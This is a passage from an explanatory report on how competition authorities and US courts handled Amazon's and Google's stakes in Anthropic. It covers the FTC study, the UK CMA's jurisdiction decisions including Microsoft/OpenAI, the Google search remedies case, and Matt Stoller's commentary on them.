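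Here Stoller openly claimed that investors gain influence over possible rivals without buying them, which he only implied in his later remarks. The statement covers Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, two of the three deals the FTC was studying. But he did not name Anthropic or discuss the terms of its deals, and he treated all the investors alike.

The staff report partly supports him, since rights to advise a developer or restrict its dealings with other cloud providers are forms of influence short of ownership. But staff found that the cloud providers used their rights to different degrees, and staff did not show that Amazon or Google had changed any decision at Anthropic. The documents also complicate his claim about acquisitions, because some of the companies thought a full purchase was possible.

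Stoller ended the statement by saying that enforcers needed to step in, "and they are." That was an overstatement, because the FTC had only asked for information.

He returned to the subject on 17 January 2025, in a thread on X celebrating what Khan and other officials had done in their last week. Richardson (2025) quoted much of it in *January 18, 2025*, a newsletter on American politics. Stoller wrote that the enforcers "went full Tony Montana on big business", a reference to the gangster who dies in a shootout in the film *Scarface*.

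Stoller included the AI report in his list of actions, crediting the FTC with having "[l]eft a roadmap for parties who are worried about consolidation in AI" by revealing the links among the five companies. The list also includes lawsuits against the tractor maker John Deere, over repairs, and Pepsi, over discounts for Walmart. "Roadmap" is a fair description of a 6(b) study, which leaves further action to others, and it is more modest than his claim a year earlier that enforcers were stepping in.

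He gave the report little space beyond that one item. His newsletter piece *Out With a Bang* (Stoller, 2025) has a similar list. The copy that a reader posted to an investors' forum does not mention the report, although Stoller called the list partial. On 22 January he and Dayen discussed the agencies' final actions in a podcast episode, *The Last Days of Antitrust Enforcement* (2025). According to the episode notes, they thought some of that work might endure.

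### What the FTC has done since

When the report came out, the FTC's technology staff also published questions for future work. They asked how cloud providers share information among the teams that invest in developers, build models and sell computing power, and whether the providers steer customers towards their own models and away from their partners'. Both questions are relevant to Anthropic, which sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's marketplaces alongside those companies' own models.

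Three days later, Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC, so the report's main critic now decided what to pursue. Lawyers at first expected him to pursue the subject. In *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs predicted closer scrutiny of AI, because both Ferguson and Holyoak had criticised the power of large technology companies. It also warned that the FTC report's narrow scope made it a weak basis for a case.

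In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. A month later another law firm, Troutman, judged the report's significance uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025). It attributed the doubt to the new administration's emphasis on innovation and American dominance in AI, which appeared to be shifting the FTC's priorities.

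It is unclear whether the FTC has examined Anthropic's partnerships again, partly because its investigations are usually confidential. The partnerships have kept growing, but the companies' documents in the study stop in September 2024. Anyone who wanted to use Stoller's roadmap to challenge the current stakes would first have to obtain the newer contracts.

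## Did the UK or the US courts act against the stakes?

Neither did. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, looked at Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and concluded that it had no power to investigate either as a merger. In the United States, the Justice Department asked a federal court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, then dropped the demand before the judge ruled on it.

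On 23 July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the Justice Department and the FTC raised some of the same concerns as Stoller in a joint statement on competition in AI. They warned that large companies could use investments and partnerships to co-opt potential rivals, and that a few companies might control the chips and computing power that developers need. But the statement didn't commit any of them to act, because each would decide its own cases under its own laws. A week later the CMA invited comments on Google's partnership with Anthropic, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

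### How the CMA decides whether a deal is a merger

The CMA can review a completed deal only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Influence.** The investor must have gained some control over the other company. The lowest degree that counts is material influence, the ability to affect the company's commercial policy, including its strategy and goals.
2. **Size.** Either the target's UK turnover must be above a threshold, which was £70 million in 2024, or the two companies together must supply at least 25% of some type of product or service in the UK.
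3. **Timing.** The CMA must send the deal for an in-depth investigation within four months of its completion, or of learning the important facts if that is later.

If a deal fails any of these conditions, the CMA has no jurisdiction and doesn't consider whether the deal harms competition.

Under UK law, an investor can have material influence without any votes. A cloud provider might gain it by supplying so much computing power that the developer can't ignore its wishes, or a lender by threatening to withdraw its money. The law therefore offers a way to test Stoller's claim that such deals are "quasi-mergers".

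| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 5 March 2025 |
| Influence | Not decided | No material influence | Material influence since 2019, but no later increase to control |
| UK turnover above the threshold | No | No | Not decided |
| At least 25% of UK supply | No | Not decided | Not decided |

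### Amazon: too small to review

Amazon's deal was too small for the CMA to review under UK merger rules. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million. It also tried several definitions of what the two companies both supplied, but their combined share did not reach 25% under any of them.

The CMA therefore didn't decide whether Amazon had material influence, which Amazon denied. But it said some of Amazon's rights could contribute to such influence, including a right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Amazon also had a right to hear first about any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA redacted that right in its full decision but included it in its *Summary of phase 1 decision*.

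The right to make a counteroffer is further evidence against Stoller's view that a full purchase was out of the question. But it doesn't show that Amazon planned to buy Anthropic, and it gave Amazon no say over Anthropic's products or prices.

The CMA found only that Amazon's deal with Anthropic was outside its powers, so ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* was misleading in describing the decision as an approval.

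Anthropic would probably be large enough to meet the size test today. Even if only 1% of its latest quarterly revenue came from the UK, that quarter's UK sales alone would exceed the annual threshold, which Parliament has since raised to £100 million. The CMA still couldn't reopen the 2023 investment because of the time limit. It would need a new event, such as a later investment that gave Amazon more influence. The 2024 decision covered only Amazon's first $4 billion, less than a quarter of what it has now invested.

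### Google: no material influence

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) is the more useful decision for judging Stoller's claim, because Google's deal failed the test for influence. Officials looked for influence through shares, supply contracts and funding, and read a large number of the companies' internal documents.

Google had no votes and no right to a board seat. It could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA also considered whether Google's expertise might give its opinions extra weight, but noted that Amazon and other investors had expertise of their own.

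Anthropic appeared to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on one company. It bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, sold Claude through several channels, and kept raising money from a range of investors. The agreements did not require it to get Google's consent for its decisions. Anthropic and Google were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

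East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic welcomed the finding and described itself as an independent company.

The CMA's finding is better evidence of Anthropic's independence than Anthropic's own statements, because the CMA could compel the companies to hand over documents. The finding counts against the idea that Google was steering Anthropic in 2024, but the CMA examined only Google's influence. It treated Amazon's role as a sign of Anthropic's independence, although Stoller criticises Amazon too.

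The CMA based its finding on the evidence available in November 2024. Since then Anthropic has promised to spend far more with Google, but it has also added Microsoft as a supplier and raised money from the public. It isn't clear whether a new review would find more influence or less.

The Google inquiry also showed how much an authority can miss when companies don't have to report their deals. In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed the first version of a side letter that set out some of Google's rights. The CMA didn't learn of those rights until April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's partnership.

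The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that the UK's CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in 2025, which brought new duties to report transactions. Those duties apply when a purchase takes a company's holding to 15% or more, so Google's stake in Anthropic, at about 13%, is still too small to trigger them.

### Microsoft: influence, but too late to review

By contrast, the CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft acknowledged this. But the time limit for reviewing that influence had long passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained actual control of OpenAI's commercial policy.

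In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later, possibly with Microsoft's help. Officials then suspected that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) began with a request for comments that December and took until March 2025 to reach a decision. The CMA found that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had recently won more freedom to get computing power elsewhere.

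The CMA added that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI raised no competition concerns. This is clearest here because Microsoft had the kind of influence the law covers and still escaped review. When the CMA decided not to investigate in 2019, AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK.

### The proposal to make Google sell

The US case was originally about internet search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads shown with search results by paying phone makers, browser developers and mobile networks to make it their default search engine. The court then had to decide on remedies.

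In November 2024 the Justice Department, still under President Biden, proposed that Google sell its AI investments and make no new ones in companies that might compete with its search engine. The department saw AI companies as possible rivals because chatbots can answer many of the questions that people used to type into Google. It feared that Google could use its investments in these companies to protect its monopoly.

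Google replied that the proposal would discourage investment in AI. ITIF (2024), a Washington technology policy think tank, objected that the court had condemned exclusive contracts, and that an investment in an AI company isn't one.

In February 2025, Anthropic asked the court to reject the proposed sale. *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, quotes the objection without naming the company. Anthropic argued that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to develop new products. It said its much larger rivals would then gain market power, "the very injury to competition" that the government wanted to prevent.

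The argument was plausible at the time. A buyer who knew that Google had to sell could have demanded a low price, which might have affected Anthropic's next funding round. The argument would be harder to make now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. The objection also shows that a developer may defend its investor even when the two compete. Anthropic had its own financial reasons to object, and its filing isn't evidence that Google told it what to say.

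The US Department of Justice dropped the demand on 7 March 2025, under President Trump. In its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), it explained that evidence gathered for the remedies hearing had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space." It was still concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future investments instead. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that Google's stake in Anthropic was among those it would keep.

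Mintz saw the change as the first concrete sign that the Trump administration would regulate AI less strictly than its predecessor. That may partly explain it, but the department still demanded that Google sell the Chrome browser, so it had not become lenient towards Google in general.

A few days later, The New York Times reported from legal filings that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. The CMA had blanked out the size of the stake in its decision four months earlier.

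### What the judge decided about AI

Mehta did not have to rule on a forced sale because the government had dropped that request. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September, he rejected the government's weaker request for advance notice of investments, writing that it "bears no relationship to Google's anticompetitive conduct."

His remedies did cover AI. He barred Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome or the Gemini app, and required it to let partners distribute competing AI products. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. He wanted to stop Google from extending its search dominance to AI. Rules on contracts and data suited that aim because Google had used exclusive contracts to keep rivals from getting the data they needed.

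Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025 and explained its terms in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The government wanted the judgment to cover any product that used generative AI. Mehta limited it to products with a principal function of answering questions on a wide range of subjects, because the government's definition would have included products that have nothing to do with search.

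The judgment might help Anthropic compete with Google, which owns part of it. Mehta had named Claude among the chatbots people use to find information they once looked for through search engines. To receive Google's data, Anthropic would have to meet security standards and show each year that it planned to compete in or with search or search advertising.

### What Stoller said

It is unclear whether Stoller commented on the CMA's decisions. He discussed the Google remedies in Organized Money's *Emergency Pod*, which he and Dayen recorded the day after the September ruling, but he did not mention Anthropic or Google's stakes in AI companies in that episode.

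Stoller thought Mehta had basically accepted Google's proposal, and called the ruling at best a major setback for the antimonopoly movement. This overstates Google's success. Google had proposed little more than a three-year ban on exclusive contracts, while Mehta ordered it to share data and search results under a six-year judgment. But Stoller was right that Google avoided the most serious remedies, including the sale of Chrome and a ban on payments to companies such as Apple.

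Stoller argued that chatbots work much better when they can consult a search engine, so Google's search monopoly gives it an advantage in AI too. He called Mehta incoherent for treating AI as important while finding that it had not weakened Google's hold on search. The two findings are compatible, because a new technology can threaten a monopoly before taking any of its customers. Mehta agreed that Google might carry its dominance into AI, but he and Stoller disagreed about how much a court should do to prevent it.

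Stoller's legal argument is more relevant to the stakes in Anthropic. He complained that Mehta had followed Herbert Hovenkamp, who co-wrote a leading antitrust treatise, in requiring a close link between a remedy and the conduct that broke the law. He argued that Supreme Court precedent requires judges to end the monopoly, whatever methods the company used to keep it. Stoller did not draw this conclusion, but under his approach a court could restrict Google's investments in possible competitors even if Google had never used those investments to break the law.

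The Justice Department relied on Supreme Court decisions that allow courts to restrict lawful conduct to prevent a monopoly from returning. Mehta relied on a 2001 ruling against Microsoft, in which an appeals court held that an illegal act does not by itself justify every remedy that would increase competition.

Stoller also blamed the Justice Department, which he thought had argued the remedies badly after the change of administration. He did not mention that the department had dropped its proposal to require a sale of AI stakes, which would have been a good example of the government asking for less.

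He criticised the ruling in BIG as well. According to *Remediating monopoly*, a net.wars column on technology policy, he predicted that the remedies would "obviously" fail to change how Google's leaders behave, and compared them to the 1995 Microsoft case. The government had to sue Microsoft again three years later.

In the podcast, Stoller said that big companies no longer feared federal antitrust cases but still worried about states and private plaintiffs. But the states had not been tougher on the AI stakes. *US drops bid to make Google sell AI investments in antitrust case* (Godoy, 2025) reports that 38 state attorneys general joined the Justice Department in the revised proposal that let Google keep its stakes.
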